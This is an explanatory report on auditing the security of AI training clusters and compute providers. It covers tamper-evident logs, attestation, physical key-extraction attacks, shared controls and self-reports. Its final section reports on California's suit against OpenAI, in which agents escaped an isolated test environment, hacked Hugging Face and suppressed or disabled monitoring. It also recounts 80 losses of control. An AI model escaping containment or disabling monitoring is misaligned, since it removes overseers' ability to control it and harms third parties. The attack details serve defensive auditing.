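A consistency proof covers only hashes, so a provider could delete the text of a record, keep its hash, and still pass the check. The auditor should also request some of the entries, or export the whole log and recompute the root from it. Recomputing the root doesn't work for a filtered list, such as the reads by one support account, because the root covers all the entries. Crosby and Wallach describe an extension that lets the log's keeper prove that a search result leaves out no matching record. It also lets the keeper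 delete old records under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else, which would help a company that has to erase employees' data after a set time.

Processing speed is unlikely to be an obstacle for access records. The 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, or about 150 million a day. Logging every exchange between accelerators would require much higher throughput.

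### Why an outsider must hold the root

A provider that keeps the only copy of the root hash can rewrite the log, compute a new tree and present the new root as the original. Proofs generated from the new tree will pass. A copy of the original root therefore has to be kept where the provider can't change it, such as with the external assessor, with the developer that rents the machines, or in a public notice. The root doesn't disclose the log entries, so the provider can share it without revealing who read what.

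Longer gaps between deposits give an intruder more time to alter the log undetected. If the provider deposits a root every hour, an intruder who copies a checkpoint and edits the log 20 minutes later may leave no trace in any deposited root. Depositing a root every minute removes most of this opportunity and produces about 46 kilobytes of hashes a day. Crosby and Wallach's design goes further and produces a signed commitment for every new event. The machine that sent the event immediately passes the commitment to auditors.

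A provider could also keep two versions of the log and show a different one to each auditor. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that this can defeat their auditing methods, and say that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. On a rented cluster, the developer and the external assessor can each collect roots directly and compare them. If the roots for the same number of entries differ, the provider has shown them different logs.

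When a Certificate Transparency log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed receipt, which is a promise to add the certificate to the log's tree within a fixed time. On a training cluster, the storage system could get a similar receipt for each record it sends to the central log. If the provider later can't prove that the record is in the tree, the receipt is evidence that the log didn't work properly. Someone other than the log's administrator has to keep the receipts.

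| What happens | What the auditor can detect |
|---|---|
| Someone edits or removes an entry after an outsider has received a root covering it | The proofs fail |
| Someone edits an entry before that | Nothing |
| The provider shows two auditors different logs | Different roots, if the auditors compare them |
| A machine sends a false record | Nothing |
| Someone switches off recording before reading a checkpoint | Nothing |

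These methods expose later changes to a log, but they can't reveal events that were never logged. An intruder who disables recording on the storage system, copies the weights and turns recording back on leaves a log that passes all of these checks. Only records from another system, or a test event deliberately triggered on the same path, can show that something is missing. A provider that advertises "immutable logs" may be describing its storage accurately, but the claim doesn't show that the logs include every relevant event.

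Crosby and Wallach stress that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log. The auditor can test the provider's verification program by having an engineer change one entry in a copy of the log and seeing whether the program reports the change. When a real check fails, the cause may be innocent, such as a faulty disk or a botched migration.

### How a machine reports what it started with

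Hardware attestation deals with the machines themselves. A chip signs a statement about the software and settings that a machine started with, and an auditor can check that statement from another building. It works in four steps:

1. *Measurement.* When the machine starts, code that the manufacturer has fixed in the chip hashes the next program before running it. That program hashes the one after it, and so on. The chip combines the hashes in a chain, so the final value depends on every program and on their order.
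2. *Challenge.* The auditor sends a long random number that nobody has used before.
3. *Signature.* The chip signs the measurements and the random number together, with a key that should never leave it.
4. *Comparison.* The auditor traces the signature to the manufacturer's certificates, checks the random number and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.

Without the random number, a provider could save a good report from January and send it again after replacing the firmware in March.

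The manufacturer burns a unique key into each NVIDIA H100 accelerator, which signs its reports with a second key derived from the first. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced this together in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* from experiments, patents and white papers, because NVIDIA has not published many of the details. An auditor who accepts such a report therefore relies on a design that outsiders have only partly been able to inspect.

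The list of approved values needs as much care as the report. The manufacturer can supply the values for its firmware, but the developer or provider has to compute those for its own software, ideally from reviewed code. A match shows only that the machine loaded the approved version, which may have a known fault.

Measurements can also fail to match the expected values when nobody has tampered with the chip. NVIDIA's Hopper accelerators (the generation that includes the H100) have a repair feature that permanently switches off faulty memory channels. The repair changes the chip's measurements, and according to an NVIDIA advisory, older drivers treated the change as a failure. At a site with thousands of accelerators, staff who see many such failures may begin to ignore them, so the auditor should ask how they resolved each one.

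### Which documented controls attestation can verify

| Documented control | What attestation can show |
|---|---|
| Servers run approved firmware | Whether the measured firmware matches the approved version |
| A logging agent loads at start-up | Whether the machine loaded it, if the measurements include it |
| Encryption mode is on | Whether the processor and accelerator report that mode |
| Staff review alerts | Nothing |
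| Only authorised people enter the server hall | Nothing |
| Every machine is in the inventory | Nothing, because nobody sends a challenge to a forgotten machine |

Even the first three rows have limits, because the measurements only describe what the machine loaded when it started. If a server has run for three months, its logging agent may have crashed in the second week, and an intruder may have changed other software without a restart. Heartbeat messages from the agent cover part of that gap. The auditor can also request a new report whenever a server comes back from repair, since it has to restart then anyway.

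Each report covers only the parts that the chip measures. Even if an accelerator's report shows no problems, the firmware of the baseboard controller in the same server needs its own check.

The auditor should run the comparison personally, because a list of passed checks from the provider is a self-report, regardless of what the chips signed. Machines that don't respond to the challenge count as unverified.

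### Confidential computing on AI accelerators

Attestation is more powerful when combined with confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates a customer's work from the company that operates the machine. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes this as separating three roles: running the chip, securing it, and controlling the data. A developer that rents a cluster would then rely less on the provider's administrators and more on the chip's manufacturer.

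The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the host's operating system never has. NVIDIA's H100 extends this protection to accelerators, but only when used with one of these processors. Before sending weights to the machine, the developer can check reports from both the processor and the accelerator, and withhold the decryption key if either is wrong. The developer then has a technical check as well as a contract to support the documented control "our provider cannot read the weights."

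GPU generations differ in what they encrypt. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 protects transfers between the CPU and the GPU, but not the GPU's own memory or the direct links between GPUs. It reports that the newer B100 encrypts both, but the researchers could not test this because no cloud provider then offered a B100 in confidential mode. An auditor who reads "confidential GPUs" in a security plan should ask which GPU model is used and which mode it runs in.

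The provider still controls parts of a confidential computing system. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examines NVIDIA's B300 system, in which a customer can verify the processor's evidence, the accelerator's confidential mode and the health of the links the customer can see. But the provider launches the virtual machines, assigns the accelerators and runs the software that controls the switches between them. It can also stop the job at any time, because confidential computing does not guarantee availability.

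Gu and colleagues tested the H100's protections on a server with AMD processors and found that it didn't encrypt everything. For example, the host couldn't read the content of certain commands to the accelerator, but it could read the bookkeeping data around them. In the slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, they conclude that the system protects bulk data "but not always the context around it". They still regard the system as a major step forward, and they reported all their findings to NVIDIA before publishing. Weights are bulk data, so these leaks are less worrying for weight theft than they might sound.

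Confidential mode also slows training. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs with it on and off on one server with eight B200 accelerators. The overhead was about 10 to 13% for training, nearly all of it from encrypting traffic between the accelerators, and 1 to 3% for answering users' requests on a well-configured system. Their employer, Confidential.ai, is a vendor in this field, but the paired design is sound and the training figure is not especially favorable to the technology. The larger limitation is that they did not measure traffic between servers, which large training runs depend on and which they expect to be harder to encrypt.

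Confidential mode can also interfere with monitoring. Asad and Grunseid note that it disables some timing and profiling tools because they could leak protected data. The provider also can't monitor activity inside the customer's virtual machine, so the developer has to record access from within it. An auditor who tests only the provider's logs will miss that activity.

### Physical attacks and the manufacturers' replies

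All of these checks depend on the chip keeping its signing key secret. In 2025, researchers published several attacks that require physical access to the server. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) observed traffic between a processor and its memory using equipment that cost under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. They extracted a signing key from an Intel server that attestation rated as fully trusted and up to date. With that key, they could sign false reports for machines that had no protection. They also got unprotected work past NVIDIA's check by presenting a report from an accelerator in a different computer.

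The manufacturers did not dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) reply says the research doesn't change its earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Responding to two earlier attacks, Intel wrote that its memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and advised customers to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected.

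AMD has since released fixes for another attack that needs physical access, though it again placed the attack outside its threat model. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), published in August, the attack could let someone run their own code on the processor's security component. The fixes for AMD's main server processors date from November and December 2025, so an auditor can reasonably expect a provider to have installed them by now.

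The exclusions are defensible for a customer who trusts the data centre and fears remote intruders, but they are a serious problem for an audit of a compute provider, because the provider has the machines in its own building. An attestation report is still strong evidence that no intruder has changed the firmware over the network, and that nobody has made an honest mistake such as forgetting to update a server. It is weaker evidence that a technician left alone with a server has not tampered with it, and weaker still if the provider wants to deceive the auditor.

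Someone who steals a single key can also sign reports in the name of machines that nobody has touched. Chuang and colleagues describe two defences that some blockchain projects have begun to adopt: checking that a machine is in a secure cloud site, and accepting reports only from a list of known processors. An auditor could visit the data centre, record the identity of each processor and reject reports from any other, including those signed with a key from a second-hand server bought elsewhere. But neither defence helps if the provider's own staff extract a key from a processor on the list. The auditor then has to rely on door records, cameras, seals on the racks and the repair history.

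### What training clusters can use today

Tamper-evident logs run on ordinary servers without special chips, and Certificate Transparency has used them on the public web for years. A provider could put its access records into a Merkle tree and deposit the root hashes with an outside party. The main work is connecting the storage systems, scheduler and management network to the log. An auditor can recommend this now, starting with records of checkpoint reads.

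Attestation and confidential computing are sold commercially, but mostly at a small scale. In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* found confidential H100s in production at two cloud providers, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* describe a mode that gives each confidential virtual machine a single accelerator, and the B200 and B300 studies show that up to eight accelerators can work together. A frontier training run uses thousands of servers, and protecting the traffic between them at full speed is still a research and engineering problem.

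*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests that confidential computing might eventually let a developer prove which data it trained on, or that it ran a particular safety evaluation, without revealing its code, though this needs more research. For a large training cluster today, an auditor can more realistically ask for attestation of firmware and start-up software on the storage and management servers. Attestation there slows training little or not at all, and one altered server could expose every checkpoint.

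## Controls divided between developer, cloud provider and data centre operator

A developer that rents its cluster often has to get evidence from two other companies. A cloud provider owns the servers, and a data centre operator may own the building and run its doors, power and cooling. The developer's security plan may say that "only authorised staff can reach the machines that hold our weights". That claim can depend on all three companies, and none of them has the records to prove it alone.

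### Badges, firmware and failed drives

The table shows one common arrangement, though contracts vary.

| Control | Who performs it | Who documents it | Who can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badge access to the server hall | The operator runs the doors; the cloud provider lists which of its staff may enter | Each documents its own part | The operator; the cloud provider, if its contract lets it see badge records |
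| Firmware updates | The cloud provider installs them; the developer agrees when servers can stop | The cloud provider | The cloud provider; the developer, on chips that support attestation |
| Disposal of failed drives | The operator's technician removes the drive; the cloud provider or a contractor destroys it | The cloud provider; the contractor, in its certificates | The cloud provider, by matching serial numbers |

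Suppose a technician leaves the cloud provider on a Friday, and the provider doesn't tell the data centre operator until the following Wednesday. The operator cancels the technician's badge within an hour of hearing, but the badge has already worked for five days too long. An auditor who tests only the operator would compare cancellation requests with cancellations and find no deviation. The auditor would find the delay only by comparing the provider's list of leavers with the operator's badge records.

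For firmware, a single setting can change who is able to carry out the control. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes NVIDIA's BlueField network cards, which have their own processor and operating system. In the default mode, a customer with full control of the server can also install software on the card, and that software remains when the server is wiped for the next customer. A provider could therefore truthfully document that it reinstalls every server between customers and still pass on a card that the previous customer had altered. The article recommends that providers restrict access to the card from the server and also reinstall the card's own software.

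A failed drive may not respond to an erase command, so the auditor can take the serial numbers of failed drives from the storage system and look for a destruction certificate for each. If 120 drives failed and 117 have certificates, the other three need an explanation, such as a return to the manufacturer under warranty. A developer can depend less on this control by encrypting its checkpoints with keys that are never stored on the drive, because the checkpoints on a lost drive would then be unreadable.

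### What a SOC 2 report leaves to other companies

A cloud provider's SOC 2 report can treat the data centre operator under the carve-out method, which is one of two options. The report then describes what the operator does for the provider but leaves out the operator's controls, so the accountant doesn't test controls such as door access. The report does list the controls that the provider assumes the operator has. The accountant also looks at how the provider checks on the operator, but the provider may only read the operator's own SOC 2 report once a year.

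With the inclusive method, the report also describes the operator's controls, and the accountant tests them. This is more useful to a developer, but the operator has to cooperate and vouch for its controls in writing. A large operator with hundreds of tenants has little reason to do this for one tenant, so carve-outs are much more common.

Anyone who relies on a cloud provider's carve-out report also needs the data centre operator's report, and the two should cover the same period. If the provider's report covers October 2025 to September 2026 and the operator's covers April 2025 to March 2026, a developer checking controls for 2026 has test results for both companies only from January to March.

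Large customers can demand wider coverage. NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management* requires the company's cloud partners to provide a SOC 2 report covering security, availability and confidentiality "across all services and DC infrastructure". That wording makes it harder to leave the data centre building out of the report, but NVIDIA accepts a Type 1 report, which covers a single date.

Some customers don't know who operates the data centre they use. *Vast.ai*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, reviews a marketplace that rents out other companies' accelerators. The marketplace claims SOC 2 compliance for itself and says many of the underlying data centres comply with ISO 27001, but it generally tells customers only where a machine is. A developer would have to find out who runs the site before it could ask for that company's report.

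A SOC 2 report also lists controls that the customer must perform for the provider's controls to work, which accountants call complementary user entity controls. They often include removing former employees' accounts and protecting encryption keys. Lambda's *Superclusters Security Overview* (2025) describes dedicated clusters whose customers can revoke Lambda's access at any time, after which "all cluster access is governed by customer controls". A report about Lambda is then not evidence that the developer reviews its own accounts. The developer can test the revocation by asking a Lambda engineer to try to log in, and should ask separately who can still open the racks.

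Leading AI labs seem to prefer this kind of arrangement. Nanos and colleagues report that the labs rent bare machines and generally give the provider only read access to its own systems. This protects the labs from the provider's mistakes, but it also makes them responsible for more controls, which the provider's report then doesn't cover.

A responsibility matrix shows this division in a table, with a row for each control and a column for each company. The provider usually writes it, and it contains no test results. Entries marked "shared" warrant distrust. If the provider and developer share responsibility for firmware updates, an update can wait for months while each company thinks the other is causing the delay. It is better to split the row into actions with deadlines, each of which an auditor can test: the provider announces the update within two days, the developer names an installation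 date within 30 days, and the provider installs the update and sends the developer the new version numbers.

### How a control disappears between three reports

Suppose the developer's plan says that nobody can recover weights from a discarded drive.

1. The plan relies on the cloud provider to destroy failed drives and cites the provider's SOC 2 report. The developer sees no need to encrypt its checkpoints.
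2. The provider's report carves out the data centre operator. It assumes that the operator disposes of drives securely and that customers encrypt sensitive data.
3. The operator's report covers doors, guards, power and cooling. It assumes that tenants, including the cloud provider, dispose of their own equipment.
4. A server's local drive, which holds a full checkpoint, fails. The operator's technician puts it on a shelf for the provider to collect, but the provider believes that the operator has destroyed it.
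5. Months later, a contractor clears the shelf and sells the drive.

Both accountants could have given a favourable opinion, because each tested only what the report covered. Neither company claimed to destroy drives. The only false claim is in the developer's plan, and the developer could have avoided it by reading the provider's list of assumptions.

To find such gaps, the auditor lists every control that one report assumes another company performs, then looks for that company's own description of each control and a test result. In this example, the auditor would look for drive disposal in the operator's report and find that the operator had handed the job back. The comparison might take an afternoon, but obtaining the operator's report can take longer because the developer has no contract with the operator and has to go through the provider. The auditor can also pick one drive that failed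 last month and ask to see where it is now.

### How the Cloud Security Alliance divides the checks

The Cloud Security Alliance published separate auditing guidelines for cloud providers and model providers in June 2026. Each control has the same wording in both guides, but the steps for the auditor differ.

| Control | Checks at the cloud provider | Checks at the model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Whether audits are planned yearly and senior managers oversee their independence | Whether the audits cover training environments and data pipelines |
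| Fixing known software flaws | Scans of hosted services, repair times, warnings to customers | Flaws in machine-learning libraries, and a sample of repair records |
| Secure deployment | Safe default settings in the templates that customers use | Approvals and security checks before a model goes into use |

The check on audit coverage is the most useful one for a developer that rents its machines. The Cloud Security Alliance tells the auditor to obtain reports such as SOC 2 Type 2 "if available" and confirm that they cover training environments. A careful auditor would notice if the developer's own report carved out the cloud provider. The steps for this control don't include comparing one company's assumptions with another's tests, so the auditor has to add that comparison.

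The division is also less clear on a real server than in the guides. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives containers (packaged applications) access to the accelerators, and a flaw in it lets a malicious container take over its host machine. The cloud provider may install the toolkit on a managed cluster, and the developer may do so on bare machines. The responsibility matrix has to name the company that updates it, or each company's auditor may leave the check to the other auditor. The two guides also address only two of the three companies in the drive example, so the auditor has to reach the data centre operator through the cloud provider.

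### The proposal to make compute providers check their customers

Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that compute providers, whose own controls need checking, should also help governments check AI developers. Providers would act as securers, protecting models and training data from theft; as record keepers, logging who uses how much computing power; as verifiers, confirming customers' identities and some facts about what customers run; and, in some cases, as enforcers, cutting off customers who broke the rules.

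The proposal relies mostly on data that providers already collect for billing and maintenance. The paper argues that this data can probably show whether a job is a large training run and how much computing power it used. These records don't reveal the developer's training data or safety tests.

If the developer agrees, an auditor could use the same records without any new law. Suppose the provider billed for 9,000 accelerators for six weeks in spring, and the developer's inventory lists no training run in that period. The auditor then knows that a model, and perhaps dozens of checkpoints, may be missing from the inventory.

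The proposal has made little headway in US law. Heim and colleagues built their case study on Executive Order 14110, which called for cloud companies to report when foreign customers trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department proposed rules in January 2024 but had not finalised them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Providers still fill the securing role because of contracts and their own commercial interest. Heim and colleagues also acknowledge that a provider acting as verifier may have a stake in the result, because some developers own their data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do.

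### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud partners

A public argument about Anthropic in late 2025 showed how much can depend on which company's staff a documented control covers. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, started the argument with *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025). The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) then in force promised strong protection of model weights against listed attackers, including "corporate espionage teams".

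Habryka observed that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered Anthropic's Claude models in many regions, and inferred that the weights were in many of those companies' ordinary data centres. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's staff could reach the servers and alter the access logs. He argued that a competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights without much difficulty, and that Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its own policy.

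The first part of this argument rests on public documents, and the last part on general security judgment. Physical attacks on confidential-computing chips support the view that such access is dangerous, but nobody has publicly demonstrated stealing weights from these servers. Habryka himself put the chance that any of the three companies would try within a year at about 6%. That low estimate doesn't resolve his objection, because he was asking whether Anthropic had provided the protection from such teams that the policy promised.

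Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same standard to every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, but that he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, instead said that the scenario was out of scope because an update in May 2025 had excluded "sophisticated insiders". Habryka objected that readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that including the cloud companies' staff would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, whereas readers would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights.

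By then, the argument was about what "access" meant. The exclusion covered insiders with access to "systems that process model weights", which a cloud technician who can walk up to a server arguably has. Karnofsky said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and wasn't sure why the policy used the other wording. He later said he considered partner staff in scope if they could reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. His impression was that the weights were highly protected against such staff, though he said he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. When the exchange ended, Habryka still thought it unlikely that the weights were that well protected.

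Karnofsky's clarification made the dispute easier to test, because it left mainly the factual question of whether a technician without authorisation could copy the weights. Outsiders couldn't answer it from published documents. The policy didn't name the people with authorised access at each partner, and neither side could point to public results from a test at a partner's site. A clause quoted in the discussion required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment. An auditor with access to the company would start with that document, then ask for the list of people who can reach the servers. With the partner's agreement, the auditor could then give a tester a technician's access and a server holding dummy weights.

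Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the 2026 rewrite the policy's most significant update yet, so an auditor should establish which partner staff the new text covers before testing any controls.

### Hands-on tests of AI cloud providers

Outsiders can learn something about providers by renting their machines. The research firm SemiAnalysis does this for ClusterMAX, its rating of companies that rent out AI accelerators. *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works* describes three sources of evidence: tests on the provider's machines, a review of its documents and certifications, and feedback from customers.

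From April to July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth. They looked mainly for outdated software with known flaws and for wrong settings. Several findings concern the separation between customers, which a developer can't arrange alone:

- On one cluster, a query on the internal network returned 532 names and endpoints, including other customers' machines, because the provider had left a default network key active.
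- On another, the testers' four servers couldn't reach each other in a basic test, but the testers could see 80 machines on the network. The provider said that it had handed over the cluster in a rush, before finishing its usual checks.
- On that second cluster, one key belonging to the provider gave full control of every server.
- One provider's monitoring dashboard used a credential that could read every customer's records. Those customers included banks and a national intelligence agency.

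The most serious case also involved a software supplier. The provider used vCluster, a program that gives each customer a virtual cluster, in a mode where customers share servers. With the provider's agreement, the testers used one customer account to run their own code in a second account, which they also controlled. vCluster's developer responded that providers should use the program's private mode to separate customers, and noted that SemiAnalysis had criticised the same choice at another provider in March 2025. One customer on the shared servers sold access to AI models, so its own customers were also exposed, and they may not have known of the provider.

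SemiAnalysis ran these tests itself and says that, for every fault, either the provider confirmed the repair in writing or the testers verified it. But the article doesn't name most of the providers or say how many of the 25 had each fault, so readers can't check the findings or work out a failure rate. The providers also knew who was testing them, which gave them a chance to prepare. The ratings reward certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, but the article doesn't say which of the providers with faults held them, so readers can't tell how well a certificate predicts the absence of such faults.

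*ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reviews 77 providers and awards medals to 19. The overall medals are a poor guide to security, which is only one of ten criteria, alongside others such as price and availability. Results can also differ within one company, so a developer needs results for the cluster it will use. Microsoft's Azure, for example, passed some of the minimum-version checks in one environment, while its NVIDIA driver was out of date.

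An auditor can repeat many of these tests on a rented cluster, within limits agreed with the provider. The auditor can quickly try to list other customers' machines, look for a link to the network card's own processor and search for keys that belong to the provider. An auditor cannot check badge records or failed drives from inside a rented server. For those, the developer needs a right of inspection that extends to the data centre operator, and it has the most leverage to get one before signing the contract.

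## How far provider self-reports can be trusted

A developer with no right of inspection has to rely on what the provider says about its badge records and failed drives. Customers, investors and governments usually have to rely on the developer's statements in the same way. These are self-reports, meaning a company's own statements about its controls, without independent testing. Security questionnaires, public safety frameworks and scores filed with a government agency are all self-reports. They cost little to collect and can include details that no outsider would have thought to ask about, but some are wrong.

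### Four sources of error

Suppose a provider writes, "We monitor all access to model weights", but one backup system that holds the weights sends no records to the monitoring system. The false statement could have four causes.

A provider's security team may not know that a backup system exists. Everyone involved then believes the provider's statement about its controls, so interviews will support it. An auditor needs an independent inventory to find systems the team doesn't know about.

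The team may know about the backup system but apply a lenient reading of the requirement, taking "access to model weights" to mean access only to the production copies. Asking the company what it counted will often reveal this, because staff who think their reading is reasonable have little reason to hide it.

The statement may be outdated. Perhaps it was true in March, the storage team added the backup system in June, and nobody revised the text.

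Or someone may have knowingly made the false statement, perhaps because a large customer would not sign a contract without it.

A false self-report reads the same whether the provider made an honest mistake or meant to deceive, so a reader can't tell the cause from the report alone. Dated internal records can help establish it. For example, a ticket from April that complains about missing backup logs shows that somebody knew about the problem, though perhaps not the person who wrote the statement. An honest mistake can become deception if the company discovers it and leaves the statement in place. Auditors need to know the cause because it determines the remedy; a larger fine, for instance, won't correct a mistake that nobody has noticed.

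### What inspectors found at US defence contractors

The best measured comparison between what companies commit to do and what they do comes from US defence contracting. Contractors that keep sensitive unclassified military information on their own networks must implement the controls in NIST's SP 800-171. In 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked the DoD Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, to find out whether they did, and it published the results in *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019).

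The auditors selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with defence contracts worth $1 million or more. They assessed only nine of these, because the other 17 had expired contracts or kept no such information on their own networks. They added a tenth company from an earlier audit. For one of the ten, the report discusses only a leak of classified information. The auditors found weak controls at the other nine, all of which had contracts requiring the NIST controls.

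| Weakness | Contractors |
|---|---|
| Slow or missing lockouts after inactivity or failed logins | 8 |
| No consistent use of multifactor authentication | 7 |
| Weak passwords allowed | 7 |
| Slow repair of known flaws | 6 |
| Poor protection of sensitive data on removable media | 6 |
| No proper reports or reviews of system activity | 3 |
| Access wider than the user's duties required | 3 |
| Missing physical security controls | 2 |

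The figure for multifactor authentication, which requires something like a token as well as a password, may be too low. The audit's summary gives seven, but its detailed text describes two contractors that didn't use multifactor authentication on the relevant networks and seven more that lacked it on some workstations.

A system administrator at one company said that multifactor authentication was a financial hardship for small businesses and believed that it wasn't standard for them, although the contract required it. An official at another company said that its strong physical security made multifactor authentication unnecessary. That company replaced the requirement with its own view of what was needed. Neither man seems to have been hiding anything from the auditors.

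The contractors also had little reason to expect a check. The inspector general found that the department's contracting offices had no process for verifying the controls before or after awarding a contract.

The audit found weaknesses at all nine contractors, but this can't be turned into a failure rate for all contractors because the auditors described their sample as "nonstatistical". The same result from a random sample would have implied with 95% confidence that at least 72% of contractors had some weakness. One weak control was also enough for a contractor to be counted. The audit compared the contractors' systems with a duty they had accepted rather than with a score they had filed, because at that time they did not yet have to file one.

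### The scores of MORSECORP and Georgia Tech

The Defense Department began requiring scores from contractors in late 2020. A contractor starts with 110 points, one for each requirement in SP 800-171, and subtracts five, three or one for each requirement it hasn't met, depending on how much harm the gap could do. Scores can fall as low as −203. In the basic version, the contractor calculates the score by reviewing its own security plan, so an inaccurate plan produces an inaccurate score. The total also doesn't show which controls are missing. A contractor with 104 points may lack six one-point controls, or one five-point control and one one-point control.

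MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. The company corrected its reported score in June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. MORSECORP admitted all of this in a settlement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP, Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

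MORSECORP reported losing 6 of the 313 points a contractor can lose, but by the consultant's figure it should have reported losing 252. Since no requirement is worth more than five points, the company must have failed at least 51 of the 110 requirements.

The admitted facts don't explain how the company arrived at its first score. The company also admitted that until January 2021, when it filed the score, it had no consolidated written security plan for each of the systems concerned. It may therefore have known little about their condition, though the government alleged that it knew it wasn't complying. The company's knowledge is clearer after July 2022, because by then it had the consultant's score. The law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *For Better or MORSE* (2025) calls this the first such settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its own score after an outside assessment produced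 a lower one.

A self-reported score may not describe the system that handles sensitive data. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000* alleges that a university laboratory doing sensitive cyber-defence research failed to install, update or run antivirus tools until December 2021. In December 2020 the university had filed a security score of 98, supposedly for the whole campus. The government alleged that there was no campus-wide IT system to score, and that the 98 described a "fictitious" environment rather than any system that would handle protected defence information. If so, the score gave no information about the laboratory's security, even if every answer behind it was correct for the imagined system.

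Georgia Tech denied the allegations, saying they mischaracterised its commitment to cybersecurity, and settled without admitting liability (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025). The Justice Department also described the claims as allegations only in its announcement. The case is therefore much weaker evidence of a false report than the MORSECORP case, in which the company accepted the facts.

### Why enforcement cases give no base rate

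Lawsuits can't show what share of all self-reports are wrong, because contractors aren't sued over accurate scores and most inaccurate scores probably never come to light.

Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts MORSECORP's settlement as the ninth since the Justice Department announced its campaign against cybersecurity fraud in 2021, and the third to focus on knowing failure to comply with NIST's controls. Those three settlements can't be used to estimate how many of the 12,075 contractors in the inspector general's list filed false scores. If 1% did, there would be about 121 false scores, and about 2.5% of them would have led to a settlement. If half did, the share would be about 0.05%.

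The people who start these cases are also unrepresentative of contractors' staff, because they had access to the facts and were willing to sue. A company with no knowledgeable security staff may have a worse score and nobody to report it.

A study could measure how often contractors overstate their security scores by picking contractors at random, having outsiders test their systems, and comparing the results with the scores on file. If 30 of 100 contractors had overstated their scores, the true rate would probably be between about 22% and 40%. There seems to be no published study of this kind for defence contractors, and there is none for AI developers. The Defense Department's newer certification programme could eventually supply some data, because outside assessors will test some companies that previously scored themselves. But those companies will have had time to prepare, so the results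 would probably understate how wrong the earlier scores were.

The percentage of AI compute providers that misreport their controls is therefore unknown, but the contractor evidence shows that large errors happen even with a written standard, a numerical score and the threat of federal penalties. AI developers have bigger security budgets than the small businesses in the 2019 audit, but no standard for AI data centres is as settled as SP 800-171, so developers have more room to interpret requirements in their own favour.

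### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He says that the company's promises about safety and security are deceptive and that it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). His office also alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

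The suit followed a July incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models got out of a test environment that the company had intended to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The complaint says that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

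OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It said that since July it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. No court has yet tested either side's claims.

The known facts fit more than one explanation for an inaccurate self-report. If engineers wrongly believed that the test environment was isolated, they didn't understand their own system, whereas California alleges that the company knew its safeguards were inadequate. In October, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported discovering that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Someone who wrote "we monitor our agents" before that discovery might have believed it. The statement would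 still have been too broad, given METR and Redwood Research's estimate that some of the agents' traffic wasn't eligible for monitoring.

Some of the most damaging evidence in the case comes from OpenAI. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to International Business Times UK, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which is different from 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A company has no obvious reason to exaggerate such a number, so it is fairly credible as a minimum, but it may be incomplete. Reuters reported that OpenAI and other AI firms have often disclosed such escapes weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. Bonta's office says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions about the incidents, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will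 continue to share information.

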